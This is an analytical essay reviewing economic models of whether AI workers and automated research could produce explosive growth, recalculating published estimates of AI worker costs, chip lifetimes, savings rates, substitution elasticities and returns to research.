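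Workplace evidence suggests that feasible automation spreads unevenly. In the studies that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues had reviewed by September 2025, AI raised productivity by 20–60% in controlled trials and by 15–30% in field experiments. Gains were generally smaller where researchers observed firms adopting it. Demand for freelance writing, translation and similar skills fell by 20–50% on online platforms, while the effects on workers in Denmark were below 1%. More than 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks, and all predate the models that now finish two-fifths of the freelance projects. They are therefore better evidence about slow adoption than about what AI can do.

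### Work that does not exist yet

All these shares are shares of a fixed list of tasks, but the list keeps growing. Nobody was a web developer in 1980. Trammell and Korinek note that new occupations have partly offset the jobs lost to automation, and that counting how fast machines take over today's tasks may therefore make full automation look closer than it is. (They add that much new work is specialisation, and that many office jobs descend from what people might once have called a scribe.)

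New tasks could keep f high for a long time. Suppose machines take over 5% of the remaining human tasks each year, while new tasks that only people can do add 2% a year to the total number. The human share then settles at about 29%, where new tasks raise it as fast as automation lowers it. Without the new tasks, it would fall towards zero. It is hard to predict which case is closer to what will happen, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues know of no academic study that tries to predict new occupations systematically.

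New work may also add more to GDP than to welfare. Acemoglu's examples include designing manipulative advertisements and defending against AI-powered cyberattacks. In one deliberately speculative calculation, such activities make GDP appear to rise by 2% while welfare falls by the equivalent of 0.72% of consumption.

Trammell and Korinek respond to the hope of endless new work by arguing that people have a finite set of mental and physical abilities. Web development was a new occupation, but it used old abilities such as reading, reasoning and typing. Once machines have all of these human abilities, they can do any new task that a person could. In the example above, the 2% of new tasks would then also go to machines, and the human share would fall by about 7% a year instead of settling at 29%.

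The reply seems right about ability, so the history of new occupations is weak evidence about a world with machines that capable. It does not by itself show that machines would be cheaper, since a robot with every human ability could still cost more than a cleaner's wages. It also doesn't apply to work that customers value because a person does it. A machine can't become human by gaining abilities, and people with more money and free time may invent new sports, ceremonies and kinds of performance in which being human matters.

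## Growth when machines can be added like capital

Once a machine can do a person's whole job, anyone with savings can buy more labour, so the machine's price limits how fast the economy can grow. Growth can then speed up even if researchers find no new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu base the second of their three arguments on this possibility.

### The growth formula

Their economy combines labour and capital in a Cobb–Douglas function:

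Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

L counts human and AI workers together, K is all other capital, and technology (A) stays fixed. People save a share s of output. They spend part of it on AI workers, at c dollars each, and the rest on buildings and equipment. Growth is fastest when 70% goes to AI workers, matching labour's exponent. A dollar of the total stock then holds 70 cents' worth of AI workers and 30 cents' worth of other capital, and each year it produces

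A × (0.7/c)^0.7 × 0.3^0.3 = 0.54 × A × c^(−0.7)

Erdil and Besiroglu set A from US figures for 2019: output of $20 trillion, capital of $70 trillion and 180 million workers. That makes A about 2,337. Human workers drop out of the long-run formula because AI workers come to outnumber them, which leaves

growth = 1,262 × s × c^(−0.7) − depreciation

At a price of c = $15,000, each dollar of capital produces $1.50 a year. If people save a fifth of that, the economy grows by 30% a year before depreciation. Growth falls fivefold when c rises tenfold, so the rate is 150% at $1,500 and 6% at $150,000. These are continuous rates, and 30% compounds to 35% over a year. If the savings rate doubles to 40%, the economy can grow by 30% with c as high as about $41,000, up from about $15,000.

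### What an AI worker costs

To estimate c, Erdil and Besiroglu divide the computation a brain performs by the computation a dollar buys. The brain figure comes from Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which compares four methods of estimating it. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second is enough to match the brain's performance. Over a year, that is about 3 × 10^22 operations.

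They base the price on the H100, then Nvidia's leading data-centre chip. They assume that it performs 4 × 10^15 operations a second, runs at 40% of capacity for three years, and costs $30,000 to buy and $30,000 to power. On these assumptions, a dollar buys roughly 2 × 10^18 operations, and a brain's worth of computation costs $15,000.

But a dollar buys those operations over the chip's whole life, so $15,000 pays for one year of an AI worker. The growth formula requires the price of the machine, which keeps working in later years. On their own assumptions, a $60,000 chip does the work of 1.6 brains, which comes to $37,500 per brain. The assumed speed is also too high, because it applies only when the chip can skip calculations involving zeros. The ordinary speed is half that, which doubles the cost to $75,000 per brain.

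Two other adjustments lower the cost. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023. By the end of 2025, the chips needed for one brain, again running at 40% of capacity, cost about $14,000. If energy and the rest of the data centre cost as much again, c is $29,000. The brain figure is also for computation day and night, whereas a full-time employee works about 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, so one machine could fill more than four jobs.

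| Cumulative change | Cost per worker (c) | Growth at s = 0.2, before depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimate | $15,000 | 30% |
| Price of the machine, not one year's use | $37,500 | 16% |
| Ordinary chip speed | $75,000 | 10% |
| Chips sold at the end of 2025 | $29,000 | 19% |
| Machines working around the clock | $6,500 | 54% |

These corrections make the argument stronger than in the published version, but the estimate of the brain's computing power affects the result more than all of them. One of Carlsmith's methods gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. With the other inputs from the last row, growth would be above 1,300% at the bottom of that range and 2% at the top. The calculation also assumes that AI software will use computation as efficiently as a brain does, which nobody can yet check.

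Market prices offer a rough comparison. In mid-October 2026, renters paid $2.74 an hour for an H100, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). If brain-equivalent software existed, running it at that price would cost about $6,900 a year per full-time job. Current models are much cheaper to run. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* put one large open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, at $1.41 per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text) on recent Nvidia hardware in July 2026. At that price, an agent handling 100 tokens a second for 2,000 hours would cost about $1,000. But no current model can entirely replace most employees, so the $1,000 would cover only part of a worker's job.

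The cost of running AI is also falling faster than chip prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, through better software, better hardware and competition. Chip improvements alone would take four years to deliver a fivefold fall. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so counting operations understates how much more work the newer hardware can do.

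### How long the machines last

Erdil and Besiroglu assume in their main calculation that depreciation is far below 30% a year. But when they price computation, they assume chips last three years, which would mean replacing about a third of the AI workforce every year. AI workers make up 70% of the capital stock in the formula, so if other capital loses 5% a year, depreciation takes 25 percentage points off growth. At the published figure of $15,000, growth drops from 30% to 5%.

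They acknowledge the problem in a footnote, but reply that even with 30% depreciation, saving 40% of output, as some East Asian countries have done, would restore explosive growth. The arithmetic is right, since 60% growth minus 30% depreciation leaves 30%, but doubling the savings rate is a large change to put in a footnote. At the updated cost of $6,500 and a savings rate of 20%, growth after depreciation is 17% if machines last two years, 29% if they last three and 41% if they last six.

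Estimates of chip life cover that whole range. Brightman, whose analysis appears in Fortune (2026), argues that AI hardware loses its economic value in about three years, although the big cloud companies spread its cost over five or six. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts useful life at one to three years. In 2025 Amazon shortened the life it assumed for some servers while Meta lengthened its estimate, as the National Law Review describes. Goedecke collects reports of chips lasting longer, including eight-year-old Google chips still running at full capacity and a statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which date from 2020.

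Much of this disagreement is about obsolescence. Brightman considers a chip finished when its revenue no longer covers its costs, which happens sooner if newer chips are much better. Without such improvement, old chips would remain competitive until they broke, but improvement also makes replacements cheaper per worker. Depreciating the stock by a third each year while holding c fixed therefore counts the losses from obsolescence but omits the cheaper replacements. Physical life is the better measure for a formula with a fixed c. Goedecke's examples suggest that six years is reasonable, although they may overstate typical life because surviving machines are easier to find than broken ones.

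### Robots and ordinary equipment

The price of robots matters more to this argument than the price of chips. The estimate of c covers only computing, but about two-thirds of tasks need someone on site. Suppose the robots for those tasks cost $100,000 each, like the spot-welding machine. If they work around the clock, they add about $15,000 to the average cost of an AI worker, and growth before depreciation falls from 54% to 23%. If each robot fills only one job, because shops close at night or patients sleep, growth falls to 10%.

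AI workers also need buildings, vehicles and tools. The US had about $389,000 of capital per worker in 2019. In the long run of Erdil and Besiroglu's model, at c = $15,000, each worker has only $6,400 of other capital. Output per worker falls only from $111,000 to $32,000, even though each worker has about one-sixtieth of the equipment. This result depends on the Cobb–Douglas function, which assumes that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is 1, whereas the best estimates are between 0.3 and 0.7. The next table recalculates growth with a CES function fitted to the same US figures, at s = 0.2 and before depreciation.

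| Cost per AI worker | σ = 1 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 6% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| $15,000 | 30% | 17% | 11% | 8% |
| $1,500 | 150% | 36% | 16% | 9% |
| Almost nothing | no limit | 95% | 19% | 10% |

When σ is 0.5, even free AI workers can't raise growth above 19%, because the economy has to keep building ordinary capital for them to use. This seems a more serious objection than any uncertainty about chip prices. But the ceiling might be higher in practice, because the $70 trillion includes housing, which AI workers don't need, and night shifts would produce more from the same factories. If this doubled what a dollar of ordinary capital could produce, the ceiling at σ = 0.5 would rise to 38%. A savings rate of 40% would have the same effect.

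### Chip supply and construction delays

Erdil and Besiroglu note that their calculation leaves out the effect of demand on the price of computation, which is a large omission. US savings of $4 trillion a year could buy 267 million AI workers at $15,000 each in the first year, more than the number of people with jobs in the US. Because these workers could use today's plentiful equipment, growth would start above 100% and fall towards the long-run rate of 30%. But buyers worldwide were spending only about $240 billion a year on AI chips at the end of 2025, so suppliers would have to deliver roughly 17 times as much at the same price. If the price doubled instead, the long-run rate would fall to about 18%.

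Recent experience suggests that supply can expand quickly. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose 16-fold between early 2023 and the end of 2025, while performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold. But shortages still occur. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described a 40% rise in H100 rental prices in spring 2026, with memory prices rising too. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden surplus by late November. These swings are weak evidence of what would happen if every saver wanted AI workers at once.

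The existing stock of AI chips is also small. Trammell and Korinek estimate that Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million brain-equivalent researchers, and that this capacity had been doubling about every ten months. Working around the clock, these researchers would do the work of some 44 million full-time employees, or just over 1% of the world's labour force. If capacity kept doubling at that pace, it would match the whole labour force in a little over five years.

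Construction takes time too. Erdil and Besiroglu represent delays by letting actual investment adjust only gradually to what people save. If T is the average delay in years and g₀ is growth without delays, the new rate is

g = (√(1 + 4 × g₀ × T) − 1) / (2T)

When the average delay T equals 1/g₀, where g₀ is the original growth rate, growth falls to 62% of g₀. For example, if growth was originally 30%, an average delay of 3.3 years reduces it to 19%. The paper calls this loss minor compared with the uncertainty about costs and savings. That is fair, but the loss is enough to take the economy well below the threshold for explosive growth. The paper's appendix also appears to invert a number, using two-thirds for the yearly output of a dollar of capital when the paper's growth formula gives one and a half. If so, delays start to matter sooner than the paper suggests.

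Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that building a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years. If all investment took that long, growth of 30% would fall to 21%. The delay reduces faster growth by more, because two years is a long wait when output would otherwise double every few months. At the updated cost of $6,500, with machines that last three years, depreciation cuts growth from 54% to 29%, and a two-year delay cuts it to 16%. If machines last six years, growth after both depreciation and the delay is 23%.

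### How much people save

Erdil and Besiroglu's baseline savings rate of 20% is in line with historical rates in the West. Savings could rise if AI makes investment more profitable and shifts income towards people who save a lot. They could also fall, since people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save now. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on wages save less than those who live on income from capital, so a falling labour share would tend to raise savings. But other models they discuss leave most capital with retired people, who prefer to spend it.

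The standard theory of saving gives a rough check on the 20% savings rate. In it, people choose a growth rate for their consumption equal to the return on saving, minus their impatience, divided by θ, which measures how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. At c = $15,000, the return is 150% a year before depreciation. With impatience of 2%, a θ of 5 gives growth of 30%, which requires a savings rate of 20%. A θ of 2 gives growth of 74% and a savings rate of about half. So 20% is not a generous assumption if AI workers are really that productive. Trammell and Korinek show that when capital keeps becoming more productive, savings can't fall fast enough to stop growth accelerating unless θ rises quickly as people get richer.

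*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) objects that production would outrun demand if the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital. At a savings rate of 20%, however, people consume 80% of output. The article's related point, that a rich collector can own far more cars than he has time to drive, is harder to answer. If AI workers double output, the same number of people must each want twice as much, whereas a doubled population would include twice as many customers for the same things.

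Erdil and Besiroglu partly accept this objection, and expect explosive growth to be much harder to achieve if AI can't also speed up research. But they reply that giving everyone the living standard of a country's richest residents would raise output by orders of magnitude, even without new technology. That seems right for spacious houses and private tutors, but much of what rich people buy, such as a view of Central Park, is valuable because it is scarce.

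### Perfect substitution and fixed resources

Trammell and Korinek describe the same route to growth with a simpler production function:

Y = AK + BL

A is now the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, and B is the productivity of a human worker. As machines accumulate, their output, AK, comes to far exceed what people produce, and growth approaches s × A minus depreciation, where s is the savings rate. Perfect substitution alone does not make growth fast. Each dollar of US capital now produces about 29 cents a year, so a 20% savings rate would give growth of just under 6% before depreciation, and replacing worn-out capital would use up most of that.

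AI could therefore replace many people without causing explosive growth. Trammell and Korinek point out that rising wages will eventually make machine workers profitable even if their price never falls. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model of the US economy, an AI worker that lasts three years is a better investment than ordinary equipment at any price below about $210,000. Growth after depreciation reaches 30% only when the price falls to about $6,400. Between those prices, firms would profit from automating, but the economy can't multiply its workforce quickly enough to grow at 30%.

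Land and other natural resources can't be multiplied at all. To represent them, Trammell and Korinek add a fixed factor with a constant share of income, which makes d, the returns to scale on accumulable inputs, less than 1. If capital grows as fast as output, then

growth = technology growth + d × growth

so growth equals technology growth divided by (1 − d), the share of income that goes to inputs people can't accumulate. Today, with capital earning about 33% of income, technology growth of 1% a year supports growth of 1.5% with a constant population. If machines replace labour and resources earn 5%, the capital share rises to 95% and the same 1% supports growth of 20%. Reaching 30% takes technology growth of 1.5%. If resources earned 10%, it would take 3%.

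This formula gives the growth rate an economy eventually reaches, but getting there may take a long time. Suppose technology grows by 1% a year, people save 20% and depreciation is 5%. If a dollar of capital initially produces 29 cents a year, as it does now, growth takes more than 120 years to reach 10%. If it initially produces $1.50, growth begins at about 25% and drifts down towards 20%. Cheap AI workers account for the difference between the two starting points, so the resource share can't replace an estimate of c.

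The *Limits* article also criticises models of this kind for relying on a knife-edge condition, because growth without new technology can last forever only if d is at least 1. That is true, but growth fades slowly when d is close to 1. At d = 0.95, growth that starts at 30% is still 24% after output has risen a hundredfold.

### Land, energy and materials

The reviews give three figures for how much sunlight humanity leaves unused. Erdil and Besiroglu compare 4.4 × 10^16 watts of sunlight with 4 × 10^13 watts of energy use, which leaves room for a thousandfold increase. Elsewhere they say people use about 0.01% of the energy reaching the Earth, which leaves room for a ten-thousandfold increase. Trammell and Korinek put energy use below one five-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the surface.

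Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what is counted. The Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, and roughly half of that reaches the surface. People use about 2 × 10^13 watts, which is about 0.01% of the sunlight at the top of the atmosphere and about one part in 5,000 of the sunlight at the surface. The thousandfold figure is based on twice the actual energy consumption and a quarter of the intercepted sunlight, perhaps because someone divided by four twice when averaging over the globe. The choice of figure hardly affects how long growth could last. At 30% a year, with energy use rising in proportion to output, a thousandfold increase takes 26 years and a ten-thousandfold increase takes 35.

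Collecting that energy would hit limits much sooner. Solar panels that convert a fifth of the sunlight they receive would need about 5 million square kilometres to supply ten times today's energy use, and half of the Earth's habitable land to supply a hundred times. Electricity does more useful work than the same amount of energy in fuel, so the real areas might be half as large, and nuclear power needs far less land. Even so, limits on land are partly limits on energy too. Erdil and Besiroglu count 1.5 million square kilometres of built-up land out of 100 million habitable, so built-up land could expand 67-fold, which would take 16 years at 30% a year. Materials look less restrictive. The rare-earth metals in electronics are widespread at low concentrations, so Trammell and Korinek expect them to remain available as long as there is enough energy to mine and refine them.

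All of this assumes that other inputs can substitute fairly easily for scarce resources. If resources and other inputs are gross complements, the share of income going to resources rises as machines multiply, and output eventually grows only as fast as people learn to use resources more efficiently. Suppose resources start at 5% of income and that efficiency does not improve. With an elasticity of substitution between resources and other inputs of 0.5, unlimited machines can raise output at most 20-fold, and resources receive half of income by the time output has risen tenfold. With an elasticity of 0.3, the limit is 3.6-fold, enough for about five years of 30% growth. With an elasticity of 0.7, it is about 1,100-fold.

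Resources earn a small share of income today, but that is only partial reassurance that they won't limit growth. Trammell and Korinek suggest that the share may have stayed low because engineers kept finding ways to use resources more efficiently. The studies they cite also find that other inputs replace energy poorly in the short run and much better over longer periods. Power stations and city layouts last for decades, so the lower short-run elasticities could matter most when growth is fastest.

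## When research feedback makes growth accelerate

Cheap machine workers can raise growth without any new technology, but growth then settles at a steady rate. For the rate to keep rising, some driver of growth has to get stronger as the economy gets bigger, and the main candidate is research. A richer economy can pay for more research, which makes it richer again. Erdil and Besiroglu base the first of their three arguments on this feedback loop and consider that argument relatively strong.

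### The r + d threshold

Their model has two equations:

Y = A × K^d

growth of A = constant × A^(−φ) × (research input)^λ

K stands for all accumulable inputs, including AI workers if they exist. The exponent λ measures how much a larger research effort immediately speeds up progress, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. The returns to research are r = λ/φ.

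Suppose technology improves by 1%. Output rises by 1% at once, some of the extra output pays for more machines, and those machines raise output again. Once the capital stock has caught up, output is higher by 1/(1−d)%. If research spending rises in proportion, it eventually improves technology by r/(1−d)%. Growth accelerates if this second improvement is larger than the 1% that started the process:

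r/(1−d) > 1, or r + d > 1

Trammell and Korinek write the condition as λ/(1−α) > β. Their α is d and their β is φ, so dividing both sides by β gives the same inequality.

For the US economy as a whole, Erdil and Besiroglu use an r of 0.32, from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by Bloom and colleagues. Growth then accelerates if d exceeds 0.68. By the replication argument, d would be 1 if machines could do all the work, which is well above that threshold. Trammell and Korinek also report a higher estimate of r, about 0.6, from Ekerdt and Wu (2024). The table shows r + d for both estimates and the number of years growth would take to rise from 3% to 30%, with a constant population and λ equal to 1.

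| d | Roughly what it represents | r = 0.32 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Today's capital share | 0.72, growth fades | 1.00, growth is steady |
| 0.68 | Machines also earn half of labour's share | 1.00, growth is steady | 1.28, 137 years |
| 0.95 | Machines do all work, resources earn 5% | 1.27, 141 years | 1.55, 85 years |

An economy can therefore pass the threshold comfortably and still take more than a century to reach 30% growth. The growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power (r + d − 1)/(1/φ + d). This exponent is only 0.21 in the bottom-left case, so a tenfold rise in output multiplies the growth rate by just 1.6.

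The starting growth rate matters far more. If cheap AI workers had already raised growth to 10%, the same economy would reach 30% in 31 years. Starting from 20%, it would take eight years. The cost of AI workers determines whether growth becomes fast, and research feedback mostly determines whether it then accelerates.

The table also assumes that output can buy the inputs research needs. People do most research today, and doubling output does not double the number of researchers, so the top row describes an economy in which machines have taken over research but not production. The value of d stays constant only if σ is 1. When tasks are complements, d falls as machines accumulate alongside the work that people still do, so an economy could pass the threshold and later drop back below it.

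In their appendix, Erdil and Besiroglu also consider a stricter version in which ideas and machines have to grow at the same rate. Acceleration then requires r to be above one-half, and the estimate of 0.32 is too low. They prefer the looser condition because ideas multiply all other inputs in the model used to estimate r, so the economy can keep adding machines even if ideas grow more slowly.

### Estimates of the returns to research

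When technology improves at a steady pace, r equals the growth rate of productivity divided by the growth rate of research effort. An r of 0.32 therefore means research effort has grown about three times as fast as productivity.

Ekerdt and Wu argue that counting researchers overstates the growth in research effort, because the average researcher became less able as a larger share of the population went into research. Correcting for this nearly doubles r. The correction seems especially relevant to AI, because a company that wants more researchers can run more copies of its best model.

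In another appendix, Erdil and Besiroglu use values from two meta-analyses that imply an r of 1, three times the figure in their main argument, without commenting on the difference. With an r of 1, any positive d passes the threshold. But a higher r does not always mean faster acceleration, because speed also depends on λ, which these values put at only 0.2. At d = 0.95, growth would take 188 years to rise from 3% to 30%, longer than with r = 0.32 and λ = 1.

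Estimates for computing are higher. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, collects several. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adds one for the algorithms behind frontier AI models.

| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 0.32 |
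| Whole US economy, corrected for researchers' ability | 0.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Frontier AI algorithms | about 1 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Problem solvers | 3.5 |
| Computer chips | about 5 |

The chip figure comes from Moore's law. Chip efficiency has doubled roughly every 18 months, while the research workforce behind it has grown only a fifth as fast. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill cut the figure to 3 because thinking is only about 60% of what goes into chip research, then double it to 6 because better chips also allow companies to train more capable models. They then lower it to 4 because the easiest improvements come first, and suggest a further cut because chips may be approaching physical limits. Each step is a rough judgement, but the errors would have to be large and all in one direction to bring r below 1. Trammell and Korinek add that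 chipmakers may have benefited from advances in other industries, in which case their own research explains less of the improvement.

Estimates of r for software are much closer to 1, the threshold above which growth accelerates. Trammell and Korinek cite a review by Eth and Davidson, who find that the computation needed for a given AI capability has roughly halved each year while the number of researchers has grown more slowly, so r is above 1. When Eth and Davidson allow for limited computing power for experiments, they estimate that r is between 0.5 and 2. Davidson and Houlden later estimated r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

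Cunningham and colleagues get their figure of 1 by dividing the exponential growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research inputs, with both tripling each year. They list estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. If research inputs still tripled, r would range from 0.4 to 2.1.

All these estimates come from years when companies were also rapidly increasing their computing power. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that some apparent software progress may be due to that growth. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones. A researcher who credits the whole gain to better software will overestimate what software research could achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

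The field also has no agreed boundary. Counting only the staff of AI companies leaves out academics whose work they use, while counting all of computer science includes many people who contribute nothing to AI. The choice matters because r depends on growth rates, and employment has probably grown much faster at the leading AI companies than in university departments.

### When only research is automated

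If machines could do research but not most other work, the loop would be weaker. When capital and labour are complements in production, adding machines eventually stops raising output. This makes d effectively zero, so growth accelerates only if r exceeds 1.

Below that level, Trammell and Korinek show that long-run productivity growth still depends on population growth, but rises from r times population growth to r/(1−r) times. If the population grows by 1% a year, productivity growth rises from 0.33% to 0.5% at r = 1/3, from 0.6% to 1.5% at r = 0.6, and from 0.9% to 9% at r = 0.9. If the population stops growing, long-run growth is zero at all these values.

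However, growth could surge on the way. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips of early 2026 could run 10 million virtual researchers, about as many as there are human researchers in the world. Information-processing equipment accounts for less than 2% of US GDP, so spending on it could rise a great deal before a shortage of workers to build chips limited it.

Suppose research effort jumps a hundredfold and stays there, r is 0.32, and productivity was growing at 1% a year. If λ is 1, productivity rises by 57% in the first year, which is the only year of explosive growth. Growth slows to 20% in the second year and about 3% by the tenth, and productivity triples over the decade. If λ is 0.5 and r is the same, growth is never explosive. It stays below 10% a year, and productivity rises by 83% over the decade.

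The burst could still have permanent effects if researchers used it to develop machines that can do the rest of the work. Trammell and Korinek think this may happen, because faster research brings full automation closer. The economy would then move down the table above, with d rising from near 0 to near 1.

They also give reasons why automated research might have a higher r than human research. Human researchers have separate brains and communicate slowly, while extra computing power can go into one larger, better-connected system, which might raise λ. If ideas get harder to find partly because no person can keep enough existing ideas in mind to combine them, φ might also be lower for a very large model. Both are plausible, but nobody has measured either.

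But some research has to happen in sequence. If each round of improvement raises productivity by 10% and takes at least six months to test, growth can't exceed 21% a year, however many researchers there are. Trammell and Korinek describe a family of models with such a ceiling, in which automation only brings growth up to the ceiling sooner. Better technology might also shorten the tests and raise the ceiling, but they note that how quickly it would do so is speculative.

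Research may also need information that people can get only by making and using things, a process economists call learning by doing. Recent AI progress relied on the huge stock of text that people had already put on the internet. If further progress requires records of what people learn at work, the supply of those records would limit research, and it would grow with the economy instead of with computing power. A laboratory could then double its virtual researchers every few months without getting twice as many useful results.

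The need for profit might also limit research. A company invests in a new process because it expects to stay ahead of its rivals for a while. If automated research makes every process obsolete within weeks, the investment may not pay off. In a model by Aghion and colleagues, automating one of two stages of research slows growth, because it shortens the monopoly that rewards work on the other stage. This problem seems less serious for governments, or for companies that use their discoveries internally.

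### Feedback across several fields

Progress in one kind of research often helps another. For example, better chips make software experiments cheaper, and better software helps engineers design chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model these links as an innovation network, in which research and automation in each sector make research in the others more productive. Growth in their model accelerates if technological and economic feedback together overcome diminishing returns. Technological feedback runs directly from one research sector to another, while economic feedback runs through output, because a richer economy finances more research.

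Cunningham and colleagues use a matrix to state the general condition for accelerating growth. Each entry gives the percentage by which the accumulation of one input speeds up when the stock of another rises by 1%. Growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole network of inputs amplifies itself, is above 1.

In the simplest network, AI does all software and chip research, and its research capacity equals software efficiency multiplied by chip performance. If a 1% rise in research raises software efficiency by r₁% and chip performance by r₂%, capacity rises by r₁ + r₂ per cent, and progress accelerates if that sum exceeds 1. For example, if r is 0.7 in both fields, progress would slow down if only one were automated but accelerate if both were.

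Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill use this rule to argue that an acceleration becomes more likely as it involves more of the supply chain. They judge that software alone has about a 50% chance of sustaining an acceleration, software and chip design together about 75%, and software, chip design and robots that build chip factories about 90%. These estimates exclude regulation and other human obstacles.

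The economic loop is easiest to see in the version of the condition that Cunningham and colleagues derive for one research field. Suppose AI agents do all the thinking in AI research, and the other input is computing power for experiments. Suppose also that a 1% improvement in software, or 1% more computing power for training, makes AI 1% more capable. If a 1% rise in AI capability raises the economy's output by y%, their condition becomes

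r × (AI labour's share of research) + y + r × y > 1

The share is the part of research effort that comes from thinking rather than experiments. The standalone y is extra output that pays for more training, and r × y is extra output that pays for more research.

| Output gain from 1% better AI (y) | r needed if AI labour is 70% of research | r needed if it is one-third |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.43 | 3.0 |
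| 0.05% | 1.27 | 2.5 |
| 0.1% | 1.13 | 2.1 |
| 0.2% | 0.89 | 1.5 |
| 0.3% | 0.70 | 1.1 |

If better AI has no effect on the wider economy, an r of 1 isn't enough for growth to accelerate in either column. If it raises output substantially, the required r falls below most estimates for software in the 70% column and close to those estimates in the other column. Including chip research, which has high returns of its own, would lower all these figures.

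Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calibrate a simulation to recent trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and 5% of tasks automated in other sectors, the simulation reaches a singularity, meaning infinite output in the equations, within six years. In the simplified condition above, moving from no effect on output to 0.05% only lowers the required r from 1.43 to 1.27. So the high returns to research in software and chips probably account for most of the simulated acceleration, and the wider economy for a smaller part. If that is right, crediting software with progress that came from growing computing power would make the simulated singularity arrive too early.

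Growth would pass 30% before the date of the singularity. If output followed the simplest hyperbolic curve from 3% growth to infinity in six years, growth would first reach 30% only eight months before the end, when the economy was still less than 50% larger than at the start. The real simulation has several sectors and need not follow that curve. But the example supports Trammell and Korinek's point that ordinary economic statistics would give little warning of an explosion that began in research, so today's normal growth figures are weak evidence against one.

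Physical delays would matter a great deal on such a schedule. If a large data centre takes two years to build, a six-year run allows for only three generations of them.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if task automation advances fast enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) offers a way to say how fast. Its research tasks are complements, and better technology does two things. It gets more work out of each chip, and it shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do. When a 1% advance in technology shrinks that share by μ%, the formula for the gain from automation implies that research effort rises by μ/(1−σ)%, provided the automated tasks have plenty of computing power. Progress then accelerates if

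r × μ/(1−σ) > 1

At σ = 0.3 and r = 1, μ has to exceed 0.7, which means each doubling of technology has to remove at least 38% of the remaining human tasks. The minimum is 62% if r is 0.5 and 22% if r is 2. Growth can therefore accelerate despite a bottleneck, but only if the bottleneck keeps shrinking at this pace. If people still have to do the last 5% of research tasks for a decade, the feedback loop stops at that point no matter how capable AI is at the rest.

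Nobody has measured μ yet. Measuring it would require regularly counting which research tasks AI can do. Epoch AI has published a first attempt at such a count, which covers more than sixty tasks in six categories and rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

### Bottlenecks in research

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, a 2025 working paper by Benjamin Jones, considers bottlenecks within research itself. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary, if computing power for AI agents grows much faster than the number of human researchers, these bottlenecks make each further addition of computing power less valuable.

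The size of the loss depends on how many research tasks stay with people. If AI does half of all research tasks in unlimited amounts, σ is 0.3, and the human researchers all move to the other half, research effort rises only 2.7-fold because the tasks are complements. Research also has diminishing returns, so with an r of 0.32 this increase eventually raises productivity by only 37%. If AI does 90% of the tasks, research effort rises 27-fold and productivity eventually rises 2.9-fold.

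Computing power for experiments could be another bottleneck. An AI company can run a million copies of a virtual researcher, but if every idea needs a large trial run, the copies have to wait for chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this would do to an explosion driven by software alone, with the stock of chips held fixed. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power:

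- If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when r exceeds 1.
- If σ equals 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research has to exceed 1.
- If σ is below 1, progress accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances, which they consider fairly implausible.

They then estimated σ using 2014 to 2024 data from four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek). Over those years, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. The simple comparison gives a σ of 2.58, so researchers and computing power look like good substitutes.

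But the models were growing too, and an experiment near the frontier needed more and more computation. When Whitfill and Wu count the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run, instead of raw computing power, they estimate σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the case where the two inputs are like left and right shoes and more of one is useless without more of the other.

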